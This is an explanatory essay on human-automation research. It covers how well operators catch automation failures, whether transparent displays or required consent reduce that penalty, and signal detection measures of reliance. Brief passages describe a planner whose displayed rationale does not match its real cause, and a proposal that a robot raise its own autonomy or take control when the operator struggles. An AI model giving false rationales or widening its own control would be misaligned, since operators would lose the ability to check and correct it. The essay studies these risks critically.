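# Can transparent displays and required consent keep people able to catch automation failures?

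## The failure-recovery penalty and how it is measured

Automation is equipment or software that does work a person would otherwise do, such as an autopilot that holds an aircraft's altitude, an infusion pump that meters out a drug, or a program that diagnoses faults in a chemical plant. A person, the operator, usually stays responsible for the result and has to step in when something goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, have known since around 1980 that operators with good automation perform better and work less hard while it is right, but often do worse when it is wrong than people who had no automation. The failure-recovery penalty is how much worse people detect and correct an automation failure because they relied on the automation.

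An automation failure here means any case where the automation's output or action is wrong for the situation, even if nothing has broken. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) lists software bugs and dead batteries, but also automation that acts in ways its users do not expect, as in the Boeing 737 Max crashes.

Designers have two broad proposals for shrinking the penalty. One is transparency, or showing the operator what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. Wickens thinks a good display could remove the penalty without reducing the automation's benefits. The other proposal is to require the operator's approval before the automation acts, or to leave part of the task to the operator. Both are plausible but easy to overrate, because an operator who agrees more often with mostly correct automation will score better on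 several standard measures without catching any more errors.

### A robotic arm and a wrong trajectory

Astronauts on the International Space Station use robotic arms for repairs, docking and assembly. *Automation for Human-Robotic Interaction* (Sebok, Wickens and Gacy, 2011) explains why this work is hard. The operator steers with two hand controllers while watching three camera views, the arm often moves on the screen in a different direction from the hand, and there are many surfaces the arm could hit. NASA trains people for the work on a simulator with a jointed arm in a large virtual room.

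Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 people act as payload specialists and fly such an arm to its targets in a simulation. Wickens's talk describes three ways of controlling the arm. Some operators steered by hand. Others also steered by hand, but an orange guidance line on the screen showed how far they were from the planned path. With the full autopilot, the arm followed the line by itself and the operator only had to watch.

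Participants practised for several hours with automation that never erred, and then did seven trials. The first six went perfectly, but on the seventh the coordinates were wrong and the planned path ran into a table. Operators steering by hand were given the wrong coordinates. For the others, the orange line was wrong, and the autopilot followed it. The proximity warning for hazards also failed on that trial, so operators had to notice the error themselves to keep the arm from hitting the table.

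While the automation worked, each increase in its level made the movements faster and more accurate, and Li and colleagues report that it also lowered workload. When the automation failed on the seventh trial, the order reversed, and the autopilot group did worst on both collisions with the table and entries into a no-fly zone. The guidance line improved on manual control in the routine trials and reduced performance very little when it was wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that a moderate amount of automation was the better choice for this job.

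This experiment was small, and each person encountered the wrong trajectory once. It also does not establish the cause. People following the guidance line were still steering, so they were both watching the arm and making decisions about it, and either could have protected them.

### Degree of automation

The three conditions differed in their degree of automation, which is how much of the work of perceiving, deciding and acting the automation takes over from the person. Researchers usually divide that work into four stages, namely gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree rises when the automation does more within a stage or helps at later stages. Wickens's example is an aid for avoiding mid-air collisions. It might display all the nearby aircraft, or only the most threatening one. At a later stage, it might offer the pilot a choice between climbing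 and turning left, or just order a climb. Degrees of automation can only be ranked, though, and nobody has a way to say whether a very strong diagnostic aid is "more" automation than a weak aid for choosing actions.

Wickens sums up the expected pattern with a lumberjack's analogy: the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The main evidence that this holds beyond one simulator is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*; three of them wrote the meta-analysis with Li. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, ranked the outcomes (counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties), and computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

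Routine performance rose with the degree of automation, with an average tau of +.51 over 16 experiments. Performance after a breakdown fell (−.34, nine experiments). So did situation awareness (−.29, eleven experiments), which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Experimenters often test it by asking about the current situation, such as the relative altitude of a particular flight. Rated workload also fell (−.24, twelve experiments), but that average just missed the usual threshold for significance, and workload rose strongly with automation in two of the experiments. Every step up in automation seemed to add some risk, and the pooled results did not show a safe middle level.

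The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing the situation to choosing the action. Across the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of this boundary, the degree of automation correlated +.68 with routine performance and −.90 with performance after a breakdown. The second correlation is less certain because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same group in Berlin.

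In the meta-analysis, "failure performance" meant taking over by hand after the automation had stopped working altogether, while following wrong advice counted as a sign of poor situation awareness. The −.34 therefore measures how well people cope once they know the automation has stopped, which is a different skill from noticing that a confident recommendation is wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the evidence comes mostly from students on laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone else, and those four give little support for the trade-off. The objection is fair, and Wickens and colleagues concede the lack of real operators in complex settings. But only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown. Another of the four, by Sarter and Schroeder, tested wrong advice. According to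 Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, the pilots in that experiment handled icing in flight worse with an inaccurate aid than with none, and the harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do. The pooled figure for breakdowns leaves out this result, which shows the lumberjack pattern in professionals.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, later tested for the trade-off with expert operators in a full-scope simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed in that experiment, while the system advising the crew kept working. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about the penalty, which concerns wrong output from the automation itself.

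### Why people miss failures

Manzey and colleagues looked most closely at what goes wrong. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system in a space capsule and diagnose its faults. One group worked by hand throughout. The other three groups each had a different aid. The first aid named the fault, the second also listed the repairs, and the third carried out the repairs once the operator confirmed. The experimenters told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Over three 40-minute blocks, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

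In the three aided groups of 14 people each, six, seven and five people followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 people in the manual group identified the same fault correctly. The penalty was therefore large, but it did not grow with the degree of automation. Once the aid supplied a diagnosis, how much else it did made no significant difference. This does not fit the lumberjack picture well, and it suggests that catching wrong advice and recovering from a breakdown may not depend on the degree of automation in the same way.

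People miss failures partly because they monitor reliable automation too little, which researchers call complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention. People may therefore be looking where they expect it to be most useful, rather than being lazy. In a model by Wickens and his co-workers, people are more likely to look at a display if it stands out, if they expect it to change often and if the task matters, and less likely if moving their eyes to it takes more effort. Long experience of faultless automation presumably lowers their expectation of finding anything. *MIDAS-FAST* (Sebok, Wickens and colleagues), from the robotic-arm project, compared a computer model based partly on this account with human results. The predicted chances of detecting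 a failure correlated with the real ones at .97, which is impressive but does not prove that where people look fully explains which failures they miss.

The life-support experiment suggests that people can look at the information they need to catch an automation failure without taking it in. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. While the aid was right, those who later caught the error and those who missed it spent about the same time on each reading. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error spent longer on the readings that contradicted it, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "looking-but-not-seeing".

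Operators also understand less when automation chooses the actions, because people remember and grasp better what they have produced themselves (the generation effect). Someone watching an autopilot doesn't have to assess the situation to choose each action, and may have only a vague idea of what the autopilot was meant to do when it goes wrong. Wickens partly blames the automation's design, because much automation gives no clear sign of what it is doing or why.

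People can also lose skill when automation takes away their practice. Pilots who seldom fly by hand get worse at it, and the life-support experiment found a weak effect of the same kind after only two hours of automated help. Each group returned to manual work after its three automated blocks. The two groups that had always carried out the repairs themselves were now better than at the start at keeping oxygen within its limits, while the group whose aid had done the repairs was slightly worse.

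People who monitor automation less, understand it less or have lost practice are often called "out of the loop". The problem is worst at the first failure, when an operator meets an error in automation that has so far been right, because nothing has prepared the operator for it. A single failure also changes how people behave. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that experience of the aid failing affected behaviour more than experience of it working. This complicates experiments, because each participant can have only one first failure, and anyone tested on a long series of errors becomes more suspicious than the operator who will be on duty when a real failure happens.

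### What counts as saved effort

People catch more errors if they redo all the work themselves, but then automation saves them no effort. To tell whether people can catch more errors and still save effort, researchers have to measure workload, which is roughly how much of a person's capacity a task uses.

The most common tool for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and the experimenter combines the six ratings into one score. Manzey and colleagues used the unweighted average, taken after each 40-minute block. Ten frantic seconds after a failure barely change a score that covers 40 minutes, and a fall in physical demand can offset a rise in mental demand.

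Other experimenters ask for a quick rating after every trial, often a single number, which lets them compare trials on which the automation was right with trials on which it was wrong. Giving the ratings interrupts the work, and people tend to settle on a habitual number. Like the NASA-TLX, the ratings depend on what people notice about their own effort.

A secondary task measures spare capacity without relying on self-report. The operator does a minor task alongside the main job, and any improvement in the minor task suggests that the main one has left some capacity free. The result can depend on which minor task is used. In the life-support experiment, people had to click on an icon as fast as possible when it appeared, and also remember to record the carbon dioxide level every minute. Automation made no difference to the clicking, so that task alone would have suggested that the aids freed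 no capacity. But automation did improve the recording, soonest for the group with the most automation.

Eye measures include pupil size, which tends to grow with mental effort, and the number and length of looks at each part of a display. They can be recorded continuously without the operator having to do anything. But pupils also respond to light, and a long look may mean careful checking or confusion. The 11 people who opened all the right readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis show that looking at a reading may not mean checking it.

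All of these measures share a weakness, because workload may fall when operators skip checks they should have kept doing. On the hardest faults in the life-support experiment, the group with the most automation completed the fewest of the steps needed to verify the diagnosis, and its rated workload also fell furthest. Some of the effort it saved was probably skipped verification. A design that gets people checking again will probably raise their workload, so it would be odd to count every added point on the workload scale against it.

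### Catching errors versus agreeing

Much of the automation in these experiments is a decision aid, which recommends a choice that the operator can accept or reject. The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, and it is the direct measure of failure detection.

Neither rate means much alone. Someone who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate, and someone who rejects everything has a perfect correct rejection rate. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists took over from radar engineering, combines the two rates into one number for skill and another for habit. Write H for the hit rate and F for the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, which is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from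 the middle of a bell curve, counted in standard deviations, so that z(.50) is 0, z(.80) is 0.84 and z(.20) is −0.84. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the operator tells right recommendations from wrong ones, separately from any general tendency to agree. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Response bias (c) measures that tendency, and negative values mean the operator leans towards agreeing.

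Suppose two operators each judge 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .80 | .96 |
| Correct rejection rate | .80 | .50 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.75 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | −0.88 |
| Correct decisions overall | 80% | 84.5% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 15 | 3 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 5 | 12.5 |

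For operator A, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68, and c is 0 because the two terms cancel. For operator B, z(.96) is 1.75 and z(.50) is 0, which gives a d′ of 1.75 and a c of −0.88. Operator B has higher accuracy and sensitivity but lets through 12.5 wrong recommendations on average, compared with 5 for A.

B scores higher overall because B tends to agree with the recommendations, and three quarters of them are right. With these two sets of rates, B has the higher overall accuracy whenever more than about 65% of the recommendations are right, and B's lead grows as the automation improves. If 95% were right, A would still score 80%, B would score almost 94%, and someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would score 95%.

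B makes 12 fewer needless rejections than A but 7.5 more wrong acceptances, so A is the better operator if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may not be the case in a shop's stock-ordering system. It plainly is in air traffic control, where a needless rejection takes some of a controller's time but a wrong acceptance can put two aircraft on a collision course.

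The same calculation shows how an experiment on a new display can mislead. If the display moves people from A's pattern to B's, the experimenter can truthfully report better accuracy and sensitivity even though more than twice as many wrong recommendations get through. Only the correct rejection rate reveals this increase. For a first failure, each operator has just one wrong output to catch or miss, so individual rates can't be calculated and the measure has to be the share of operators who catch it.

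A transparent display or a consent requirement therefore works only if operators who have it reject more of the automation's wrong output than operators using the same automation without it, and if their workload stays clearly below that of doing the job by hand.

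## The argument that a transparent display can remove the penalty

Christopher Wickens, an emeritus professor of aviation and psychology at the University of Illinois, has made the most direct case for transparency. Wickens set it out in five steps in the NASA talk of October 2021:

1. Automation lowers workload and improves performance while it is right.
2. Automation can fail.
3. When it fails, people may respond poorly, because they have lost situation awareness.
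4. The higher the degree of automation, the larger the benefit while it is right and the larger the loss when it fails.
5. A transparent display restores situation awareness and so softens the fall.

If all five hold, designers can use strong automation and, by adding a good display, still have operators who can cope when the automation fails. Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch", meaning a cure for the failure problem that does not reduce the automation's benefits.

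### From helpful automation to lost awareness

Wickens reasons that automation helps because nobody would use it otherwise, but this is a weak argument, since companies also automate to save wages. There is better evidence that automation helps, but only when it is right often enough. Some air traffic controllers have aids that warn them when two aircraft are going to come too close. Wickens puts the reliability of these aids at 70–80%, and says they do better than unaided controllers above about 75%. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2017) found that an imperfect aid that recommends a manoeuvre also helped, in both light and heavy traffic, provided its reliability was above a threshold.

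Wickens lists accidents to show that people sometimes cope badly when automation fails, including Three Mile Island, the Air France crash over the Atlantic and the 2013 Asiana crash at San Francisco. Accidents can't show how the same crews would have done without automation, because nobody flew the same flights by hand, so the argument depends on experiments for that comparison.

Wickens describes two kinds of lost awareness. People may not notice that something is wrong, as when a China Airlines crew failed to monitor engine thrust and the aircraft rolled over, or they may notice but not understand what the automation is doing. The robotic-arm project gives some reason to think that noticing is not the whole problem, because real operators missed more failures than the project's model of where people look had predicted. Wickens comments, "The eyeball is attending. The mindball is not." Lost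 skill is a separate problem that has little to do with awareness. A display does not replace missed practice, so even an ideal one would probably leave part of the penalty in place.

The evidence is thinner for the claim that awareness falls as automation rises, and I would doubt this part of the argument most. Wickens grants that the effect in the meta-analysis was weak, although significant, and that correlation need not mean causation.

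Experimenters chose the degree of automation in each condition, so it is reasonable to attribute the drop in awareness to automation. Performance after a failure also fell as automation rose, but because experimenters did not set awareness directly, something else, such as lost practice, could have caused that drop. If so, a display that raised awareness would do little to improve performance after a failure.

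Researchers also dispute whether expert crews lose awareness at all. In Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear simulator experiment, measured awareness rose with the degree of automation, and in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) they stand by their doubts that the lumberjack pattern applies to complex work. Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open. They object that the crews rated which plant readings mattered but did not report their current values, and that the same crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

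### Two causes of lost understanding

Wickens gives two possible reasons why people understand less when automation does more, and each has its own remedy.

One possible cause of the penalty is the generation effect. A controller who decides that an aircraft should climb has to find out what is flying above it, a step the controller can skip when accepting a recommendation to climb. If this is the cause, the remedy is to lower the degree of automation so that the person produces more of the responses. Wickens calls this remedy "No free lunch" because it reduces the loss when the automation fails but also reduces the benefit when it works.

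The other possible cause is that people can't see what the automation is doing. If so, a better display could show them, without the automation doing any less of the work. Removing the penalty this way depends on the second explanation being largely right.

The two explanations differ on how much people should improve at handling failures when a designer adds a good display to a strong aid and changes nothing else. They should do no better than before if passivity is the only problem, but the extra loss that comes with strong automation should disappear if the only problem is poor visibility. A partial recovery could mean that both causes contribute or that the display was mediocre.

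### The air traffic test

The main supporting experiment is in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021), co-written by Wickens. It concerns air traffic controllers, who have to deliver aircraft on time while keeping each one out of the protected zones around the others. A "loss of separation" occurs when one aircraft enters another's zone.

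Controllers usually watch traffic on a radar screen that shows it from above. This view conveys height poorly, which matters when aircraft climb or descend through each other's levels. The experiment combined two tools. A conflict resolution aid recommended a manoeuvre, such as a climb, which the controller could accept or reject. A vertical situation display showed the traffic from the side, with altitude on one axis and distance along the track on the other.

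Wickens's talk describes the procedure but pools two of Trapsilawati's experiments, so its totals may not match those of the 2021 article. All 48 participants had some air traffic control experience, and half of them had the vertical display. They first handled several blocks of traffic with an aid that was always right. Then the aid recommended a manoeuvre that solved the original conflict but sent the aircraft towards a third aircraft. The aid failed in this way on one trial in six, which made it 83% reliable. The main measure was the percentage of conflicts that participants resolved without a loss of separation. The experimenters also tested situation awareness by asking participants about the state of the airspace.

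While the aid was correct, the vertical display improved performance a little. When the aid first failed, performance dropped a lot among participants without the display and considerably less among those with it. Participants with the display also had better situation awareness, and Trapsilawati and colleagues report that the display lowered workload.

This is better evidence than a gain in overall accuracy would be. A controller who agreed more often would have accepted the bad manoeuvre and caused a loss of separation, so a greater tendency to agree can't explain the result. A greater tendency to reject advice could explain it in principle, because a suspicious controller can still resolve every conflict by hand. But that would have meant more work, and the display reduced workload.

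An earlier conference paper supports the same conclusion. In *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) found that the aid and the vertical display each benefited novices and professional controllers, in light and heavy traffic, even when the aid was imperfect. The paper comes from the same research group and uses the same two tools, so it adds little independent support.

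### What the percentages mean

Trapsilawati and colleagues' 2021 article gives three headline figures, and only one of them concerns transparency at a failure.

| Figure | What changed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | Better conflict resolution with the aid | Doing the task by hand |
| 46.4% | Lower workload with the aid | Doing the task by hand |
| 30% | Part of the first-failure loss that the vertical display offset | The whole loss in performance at the first failure |

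The first two figures measure the benefit of the automation, which would remain if a transparent display removed the penalty without a trade-off. The 46.4% is a drop in a workload score, and does not mean that controllers did roughly half as much work.

The 30% figure is harder to interpret. In an invented example, controllers normally resolve 90% of conflicts but only 50% at the first failure, a loss of 40 percentage points. If the display offset 30% of that loss, it would recover 12 points, raising the success rate to 62% and leaving 70% of the loss in place. That is the literal meaning of the article's wording, but it might instead describe a gain of 30 percentage points, which would raise the success rate to 80%. Wickens's remark that the display mitigated the penalty "a lot" fits the larger effect better.

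The difference would matter a lot to a designer, but it amounts to only a few participants. Each half of the pooled experiments had 24 participants with one first failure each, so one participant accounts for about four percentage points. A gain of 12 points would be about three people, and a gain of 30 points about seven.

On the literal reading, the display reduced the penalty but did not come close to removing it. That would fit the view that passivity causes some of the harm. The talk closes with the more modest claim that transparency can "soften the fall".

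The measured penalty also depends on the baseline. A conflict involving a third aircraft may be harder than an ordinary one, with or without automation. If the loss is measured as the drop from routine performance, some of it may come from the harder problem rather than from reliance on the aid. Isolating the true failure-recovery penalty requires a comparison with controllers who handle the same three-aircraft conflict unaided.

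### The missing comparison

Wickens's case joins the air traffic results to the robotic-arm experiment, because neither covers the whole argument. Together they tested these combinations:

| | Without a transparent display | With a transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Low-degree aid, right | Robotic arm | Neither |
| Low-degree aid, wrong | Robotic arm | Neither |
| High-degree aid, right | Robotic arm and air traffic | Air traffic |
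| High-degree aid, wrong | Robotic arm and air traffic | Air traffic |

The air traffic work did not test what happens when a low-degree aid fails, such as one that detects conflicts but leaves the solution to the controller. Wickens acknowledges that "the full experiment remains to be done". Without it, nobody can tell whether the vertical display reduced the penalty from a strong aid's failure to the level of a weaker aid's. The robotic-arm results can't answer this either, because steering an arm past a table and separating aircraft are different tasks with different kinds of failure.

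Designers need to know how a strong aid with a transparent display compares with a weaker aid, because the weaker aid is the obvious alternative, as the guidance line was for the robotic arm. If a simple conflict detector did as well in air traffic control, a strong aid with a display would have to beat it on routine work without doing worse when the automation fails. The existing results show only that the strong aid is better with the display than without it.

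### Raw data and reasoning

For Wickens, transparency includes both an explanation of the automation's behaviour and a clear picture of the raw data it is processing. Designers can provide either while the automation is running or beforehand, as training. The air traffic experiment tested only a live picture of the traffic.

One of Wickens's sketches of the vertical display also marks the recommended manoeuvre, so controllers may have been able to see where a climb would lead. But the display did not show why the aid recommended a climb, which aircraft it had taken into account or how it had compared the alternatives. Controllers could catch the error without this information because they only had to see that another aircraft was in the way.

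The display may therefore have worked by giving controllers an independent way to check the aid, rather than by making the aid easier to understand. Wickens's description of the two tools as forms of automation "examined in parallel" is consistent with this reading. The awareness results don't settle this, because the questions were about the airspace, not the aid. A controller could learn a flight's altitude from the vertical display without knowing how the aid chose its manoeuvres.

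If the side view had included only the two aircraft in the original conflict, because those were the only ones the aid had considered, it would have shown the aid's reasoning accurately. It would also have shown the climb solving the problem, and would probably have made the controller more willing to accept the climb. The real display was useful because it included the aircraft that the aid had missed.

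Showing operators raw data and showing them the automation's reasoning probably help with different failures. Raw data can reveal that a recommendation ignores something important, as in the air traffic test, but they are less useful when the data are wrong. In the Boeing 737 Max crashes, a faulty sensor misled the automation. Displaying that sensor's reading would only have repeated the error, though a reading from the second sensor could have exposed it. Reasoning is more useful when the automation has correct data but is pursuing a goal the operator does not expect, because the data alone may not show what the automation will do next.

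The benefit of displaying raw data also depends on what people could already see. The controllers' ordinary screen gave them no side view, so the new display showed them information they had lacked. More raw data would have done little to help the people in the life-support experiment who opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. They needed something to make them notice that the readings contradicted the diagnosis.

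## What transparency discloses: intent, reasoning and expected outcomes

The vertical display in the air traffic experiment gave controllers a better view of the traffic but little view of the aid advising them. Researchers usually use "transparency" to mean a view of the automation itself. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call this "seeing into" the automation because the operator can see its inner workings.

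Some engineers use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense, for automation that users "see through" and no longer notice. Someone steering a distant robot may want to feel as if no machine stood in between, so designers reduce the delay in the controls and surround the operator with the remote scene. This can give the operator a clearer view of the remote site, but it hides what the automation is doing, which the operator has to inspect to catch its errors.

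### Three levels of disclosure

The definition that experimenters use most comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as the quality of an interface that lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. An agent, in this literature, is a program or robot that pursues a goal with some independence. Their model, known as SAT, sorts what a display can disclose into three levels:

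- **Level 1, intent:** the agent's current state, its goal and the actions it proposes.
- **Level 2, reasoning:** why it proposes those actions, and which constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3, outcomes:** what it predicts will happen, how likely success is and how uncertain the prediction is.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the levels with a planner that assigns unmanned vehicles to missions. In a simplified version of their example, the planner has to send a vehicle to search a stretch of coast, and it recommends a drone although a boat is closer. The screen could show that same recommendation in three ways:

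| Display | What is on the screen | An error the operator could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The goal, and a dashed line from the drone to the search area | The planner has the wrong search area |
| Intent and reasoning | Also a bigger icon for a vehicle that can arrive sooner, and a fainter one for a vehicle that lacks the right equipment | The planner has an out-of-date list of the boat's equipment |
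| Intent, reasoning and outcomes | Also the arrival time, the chance of success, a wide margin around an uncertain route and a warning colour on an old weather report | The forecast depends on weather that has since changed |

With the intent display alone, the choice of the drone looks odd, and the operator can't tell whether it is a mistake. Once the screen shows the boat as a large but faint icon, the operator can see the planner's reason at a glance: the boat would get there first but can't do the job. Catching each error in the table still takes some outside knowledge. An operator who hasn't heard that the boat got a new camera this morning will find the planner's reason convincing.

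The levels follow the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating), each of which builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues do not require a display to add the levels in that order, and suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. But all 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed added each new kind of information to what was already shown, so when a fuller display helps, the reason could be either the kind of information or the amount.

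One kind of information may also help people understand another. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment in which people monitored a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They answered questions about the robot's reasons better when the screen showed the robot's predictions along with those reasons. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve their answers further.

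According to Chen and colleagues, operators should trust automation less when a display reveals that it is unreliable. They want operators to accept right recommendations and override wrong ones, which in signal detection terms means high rates of hits and correct rejections. They also list an outcome that those two rates leave out, in which the operator overrides a wrong recommendation but replaces it with a different wrong choice.

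### Lyons's model of people and robots

Joseph Lyons, of the US Air Force's research office, had proposed a broader model a year earlier in *Being Transparent about Transparency*. The model separates what a system should tell people about the robot from what it should tell them about its understanding of them. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes both parts.

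The half of Lyons's framework about the robot covers its purpose, its current task, its method of analysis and what it senses around it. Task and analysis correspond roughly to intent and reasoning in the SAT model, but predicted outcomes have no separate category. Lyons puts more weight on how the machine works in general. If operators know that a robot locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with ground sensors, they can distrust its output when someone has tampered with the sensors. They should also know beforehand whether and when the robot can override an order.

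The half about people covers who is responsible for which task, and whether the system has detected that the operator is tired or distressed. A clear division of tasks should help operators catch failures, because an unclear one can leave a check assigned to neither the operator nor the system. Detecting fatigue or distress is less clearly helpful. When the operator is struggling, Lyons would let the robot recommend more autonomy for itself, or take control if safety is at stake. That would increase the degree of automation when the operator is least able to check it.

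The SAT model has influenced experiments more than Lyons's model has. Of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, eight used the SAT model, one used Lyons's, and the rest drew on a mixture of sources.

### What counts as transparency

According to Lyons, a system can give this information before, during or after the work. The timing makes a large difference to catching a failure. Training can teach an operator that the planner relies on weather reports, but only a live display can show that today's report is six hours old. An explanation given afterward may prevent a later accident, but it comes too late for the operator to catch the current failure.

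An alarm arrives in time, but it signals only that something has crossed a limit. The proximity warning in the robotic-arm experiment did not show where the arm was heading or why, and when it failed along with the guidance, the operators had nothing to compare. A display of the planned path, drawn over the table the arm was about to hit, would have been transparent even without an alarm.

A display can also be accurate but hard to interpret. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, participants guided a convoy with help from RoboLeader, a program that recommended route changes. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and others saw the reason and the time of the report behind it. In the first of two experiments, where participants knew little about the alternative route, seeing the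 reason made them less complacent and improved their choices. Those who also saw the time did about as badly as those who saw no reason. The time was correct, but people may not have known what to conclude from an hour-old report.

The experimenters labelled the display with the time "high transparency", but it was probably less transparent than the simpler one by Chen and colleagues' definition, which depends on what the operator comprehends. However, if a display counts as transparent only when people understand it, the claim that transparency improves understanding is true by definition and no experiment could refute it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by classifying displays by their content and measuring understanding separately, but few have done both. Of the five early studies that Bhaskara reviewed, one measured situation awareness, and none tested whether participants had formed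 an accurate idea of how the agent worked.

A rationale can also read well without giving the real cause of the output. Suppose the planner chose the drone because of an old fog report, while a separate piece of software captioned the choice "best camera for this search". If the caption is true, an operator who checks the camera will find nothing wrong and will approve the plan without learning about the fog report. Chen and colleagues' second level concerns the reasoning behind the agent's actions, so this caption does not qualify.

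Operators can't detect the substitution from the screen. A designer could test for it by changing the fog report and checking whether the recommendation changes while the stated reason stays the same. A true caption can still give useful information about the vehicles, but it doesn't explain why the planner made its choice.

### Two experiments on defending a base

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the SAT model on a decision aid. College students supervised unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles defending a military base. Before each mission they received four intelligence messages, two of which mattered. A simulated agent then recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative, and the students had to pick one. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays, and Plan A was the wrong choice on three of every eight.

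The basic display briefly described the plan. The reasoning display added text about factors such as speed and coverage, and a pie chart whose wedges showed how each factor affected the recommendation. The uncertainty display also used faint wedges and icons to mark what the agent could not determine, with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". These statements are about conditions in the field, whereas a confidence display gives the chance that the recommendation is right.

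Bhaskara reports the hit rates and correct rejection rates, or differences from which they can be calculated. The values in the last two rows come from applying the signal detection formulas to these group averages, so they only approximate what individual participants did.

| | Basic | Reasoning added | Uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Correct rejection rate | 55% | 67% | 81% |
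| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.83 | 1.57 | 2.10 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.17 |

Participants accepted 45% of the wrong plans with the basic display and 19% with the fullest one. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell right plans from wrong ones, more than doubled, and their lean towards agreeing was, if anything, slightly weaker with the fullest display. Adding the agent's reasoning helped with right and wrong plans about equally. Adding information about uncertainty helped almost entirely with the wrong ones, and Bhaskara concludes that it encouraged participants to question the agent. They had not simply become more suspicious, because they still accepted the right plans as often as before.

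Response times and NASA-TLX workload ratings did not differ between the displays. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) reports that objective measures of workload did not rise either. Participants also trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, even though they rejected more of its wrong plans. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests this may be because people come to trust an agent that shows when it is uncertain.

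All three displays included the agent, so the experiment can't show how much effort the agent saved compared with planning by hand. The experiment also made recovery unusually easy. Whenever Plan A was wrong, Plan B was the better choice, so a participant who doubted the recommendation could already see the better plan on the screen. As Chan points out, participants could not reject both plans or change either. They therefore could not make the extra kind of error that Chen and colleagues describe, in which someone rejects a bad plan and then devises a worse one.

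Chan also explains that the agent was wrong because outside information, such as the commander's intent, had changed. Participants had that information and could check the plan against it. The facts and reasons on the display were always accurate, even when the recommendation was not. These conditions were close to ideal for transparency, and the results do not cover an agent whose stated reasons are mistaken or invented.

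Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used the same kind of task with a redesigned screen. Participants again made better decisions with the fuller displays, and were better at matching their trust to whether the agent was right. They did not report a significant rise in workload, but they took longer to decide, probably because they had more to read. The redesign moved most of the transparency information into a separate panel of text and sliding bars below the map, which may partly explain why participants took longer here but not in Mercado's experiment.

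Accounts differ on which displays the follow-up compared. Stowers and colleagues describe a basic display, one that added reasoning, and one that added both reasoning and uncertainty. According to the 2018 overview of the SAT work, every display included reasoning, and the fuller ones added predictions and then uncertainty. If the overview is right, the follow-up supports the value of predictions and uncertainty but can't confirm that reasoning improves on a bare recommendation.

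### Why frequent errors make a different test

Mercado's agent was right on 62.5% of missions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites a reliability threshold of 70%, above which people become more likely to rely on automation. Because the agent fell below that threshold, many participants may never have relied on it much, and the failure-recovery penalty comes from reliance. If participants already compared both plans on every mission, they had no complacency for a transparent display to reduce.

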